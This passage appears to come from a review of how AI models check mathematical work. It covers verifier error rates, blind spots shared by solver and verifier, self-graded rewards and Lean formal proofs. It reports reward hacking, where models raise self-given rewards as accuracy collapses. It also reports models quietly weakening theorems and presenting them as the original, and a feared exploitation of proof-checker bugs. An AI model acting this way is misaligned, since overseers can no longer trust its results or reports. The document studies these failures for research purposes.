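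Chen and colleagues also tested the models on solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training to check raised the smallest model's share of correct verdicts from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training to solve left it at 46.0%. This fits their main claim that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check answers. But for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, training to solve raised the share from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training to check, which raised it to 69.5%. They did not test larger models or separate missed errors from false alarms.

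The researchers attribute the shorter solutions to better-timed checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the model trained to check recovered from them more often than the other models did. However, models correct planted errors more easily than their own. Alternating between training to solve and training to check gave the best overall results, raising average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points compared with training only to solve.

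### How good a check has to be

A verifier that makes many errors can still help a solver. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a condition under which this happens in a simplified setting. In this setting, a model solves a problem in a fixed number of steps and checks each step right after writing it. If it rejects a step, it tries again until it accepts one. The final answer is wrong if the model accepts even one wrong step.

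Let e₊ be the share of wrong steps that the check accepts and e₋ the share of right steps that it rejects. If neither the solver nor the check is perfect or useless, checking does at least as well as not checking exactly when:

e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

The check's detection rate is 1 − e₊ and its false-alarm rate is e₋, so the condition means that the check must flag wrong steps at least as often as it flags right ones. If the two rates are equal, checking changes nothing. The reason is visible in the chance that an accepted step is right. If μ is the chance that a newly written step is right, then:

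chance that an accepted step is right = μ(1 − e₋) ÷ [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

Suppose a model gets 90% of its steps right and a problem takes ten steps. Without checking, the model solves the problem 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. A mediocre check might accept 40% of wrong steps and reject 20% of right ones, so that its error rates add up to 0.6. An accepted step is then right with probability 0.72 ÷ 0.76, or 94.7%, and the model solves the problem 58% of the time. Because it retries rejected steps, it attempts about 13 steps instead of ten. If the check instead accepts 70% of wrong steps and rejects 50% of right ones, its error rates add up to 1.2 and the model solves the problem 24% of the time, less often than without checking.

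The condition is easy to meet, yet many self-checks fail to help. Even the lenient recheck described earlier meets it, with error rates of 90% and 2%, but that recheck lowered accuracy because the model replaced every right answer it flagged with a wrong one. The theorem assumes that each new attempt is as likely to be right as the first. In practice, a model that has just rejected its work often can't do the step it got wrong, and its next attempt may repeat the mistake. Yu and colleagues show that the limit on false alarms becomes stricter when rejected attempts make later success less likely.

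Researchers tested self-checking on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 1 to 16 million parameters. The models learned to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles without using ordinary language. Checking improved most models' accuracy on harder problems, especially when they rarely rejected correct steps. Learning to check also made some models better at multiplication even when they didn't check during the test, which supports Chen and colleagues' result. Going back to earlier steps helped in Sudoku, where a wrong grid often visibly breaks a rule, but not in multiplication, where a wrong intermediate sum looks like any other number.

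Reinforcement learning for correct final answers then made the multiplication models reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that training pushed the models towards approving their work because false alarms use up a limited number of attempts. The models were tiny, but the result illustrates why DeepSeek rewarded correct verdicts directly.

### Errors that the solver and the verifier share

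DeepSeek's verifier and generator come from the same line of models. The team started each round's generator from the latest verifier and, from the second round on, started the verifier from a model trained both to write proofs and to check them. An argument that convinces the generator may therefore convince the verifier too. *Verification Mirage* found a similar problem outside mathematics, with models favoring their own wrong answers to medical questions.

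Repeating a check does little to catch shared errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each mistake its own probability of passing the verifier. Suppose that 10% of a generator's wrong proofs contain a mistake the verifier never notices, and that each check has a 25% chance of accepting any of the others. One check would then accept 32.5% of the wrong proofs. If the checks were independent, eight of them would all accept a wrong proof about once in 8,000 cases. Instead, all eight would accept about 10% of the wrong proofs, and more checks could not bring that share below 10%.

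Accepting a proof only when every check passes it also means rejecting more correct proofs. If each check independently rejects 5% of correct proofs, eight checks together reject 34% of them. The same theory implies that developers should test a verifier on errors made by the generator it will work with, because tests on random or planted errors can make it look much better than it is.

Experts found that the proofs that passed all 64 checks for the solved problems were correct, which is some evidence that DeepSeek's blind spots were small at contest level. This evidence doesn't extend to research problems, where experts may not yet know which plausible arguments fail.

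### Where nobody can mark the work exactly

All of this training depends on someone knowing, at least at the start, which work is correct. A model that grades itself without any outside evidence can learn to give itself higher grades without improving. One common method treats a model's most frequent answer as correct, so the model can earn a perfect reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a run in which the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose. In one large comparison, every self-generated reward failed in this way within roughly 1,000 training steps.

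A little outside evidence can prevent the collapse. In one study covered by the review, correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. DeepSeek's procedure is an intermediate case, because it stopped using human labels in its last two rounds but its verifier and meta-verifier had both learned from experts first.

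Many tasks have no agreed standard of correctness, and a checklist is a common substitute. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model lists the requirements for each instruction and another marks a response against them. Training on these marks made a model with about 7 billion parameters follow instructions better. It also raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 2.0 to 2.6 points, although this training included no mathematics. For these main results, an outside model did the marking. An essay can also meet a checklist's requirement of five paragraphs without making a sound argument.

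Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to open-ended tasks, looks harder. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) finds that models improved at mathematics and code almost regardless of which tasks they trained on, but improved on open-ended tasks only with a reward model and open-ended prompts. An exact checker soon stopped helping on such tasks. The study measured how well models performed, not how well they checked their work, and it did not use long reasoning. Its results give little reason to expect that a model trained to find gaps in proofs will find them in a legal argument or a research plan. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond mathematics. Even within mathematics, Yu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly improved their models on multiplications with more digits than those in training.

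### Formal proof checking

A proof checker such as Lean avoids a shared blind spot because it does not judge whether an argument is convincing. A person or model writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel applies fixed rules to check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A proof with a gap fails the check, even if a reader might overlook the gap.

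A striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came as Lean code with a four-page note but no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, far too many for a referee to read.

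Within a day, Lean's users had confirmed the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four tests:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
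4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first test required mathematical judgement, and it covered a short statement instead of 17 million lines. The fourth provides the independence that repeated checks by one model lack, which matters because checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people feared that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one try without being asked to. Breitner's own checker, which the community used on the Riemann proof, has been formally verified.

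Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author says it means. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the rule that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 when a and b are not negative. If a model writes the rule only for numbers that are at least 1, Lean will accept a valid proof of it, even though the proof doesn't cover a = ½. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that models sometimes changed a theorem in this way and presented the result as the original.

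Mickus and Petkevičius audited a joint project that seeks faster ways to multiply large whole numbers. Five of its ten parts were marked "Proved", but two of those proved only special cases, while the other three established the full claim. They also examined a session in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, none of which advanced the open problem the model was supposed to solve.

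Models can help to compare formal statements with the originals, but different models make different kinds of errors. In results that Mickus and Petkevičius cite, 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted as faithful were weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol accepted no weaker statements but recognised only 52.4% of the faithful statements.

A Lean proof also doesn't necessarily show that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not match its Lean version. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but a reader can't rely on the Lean check to confirm the written argument.

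Translating proofs into Lean can also take a long time. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another criticise them until it found nothing wrong. The approved proofs covered five of the six 2025 IMO problems and almost a third of 66 open conjectures. They planned to follow this with a Lean check and a human check of each statement, but formalising the proofs took much longer than expected. They therefore warned readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct yet.

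Smaller external checks can cover part of a solution. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models test an answer against the problem's conditions and then check the reasoning claim by claim, using mathematical software for the calculations. A solution had to pass both tests. Without any training, the method's average accuracy across seven model settings was 13.5 points higher than that of the strongest rival method. However, the 170 problems all had final answers, and a model still chose what to calculate and judged whether the solution passed.

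Developers have also begun to use Lean during training. In one study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, a model's most common answer counted as correct only if a Lean proof supported it, and the resulting models did about as well as models trained with the true answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier of ordinary written proofs on labels derived from formal ones. In its test set, a written proof counts as correct only if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the steps match. Lean can guarantee that the formal proof is valid, but whether it matches the written proof depends on the reviewing model's judgement.
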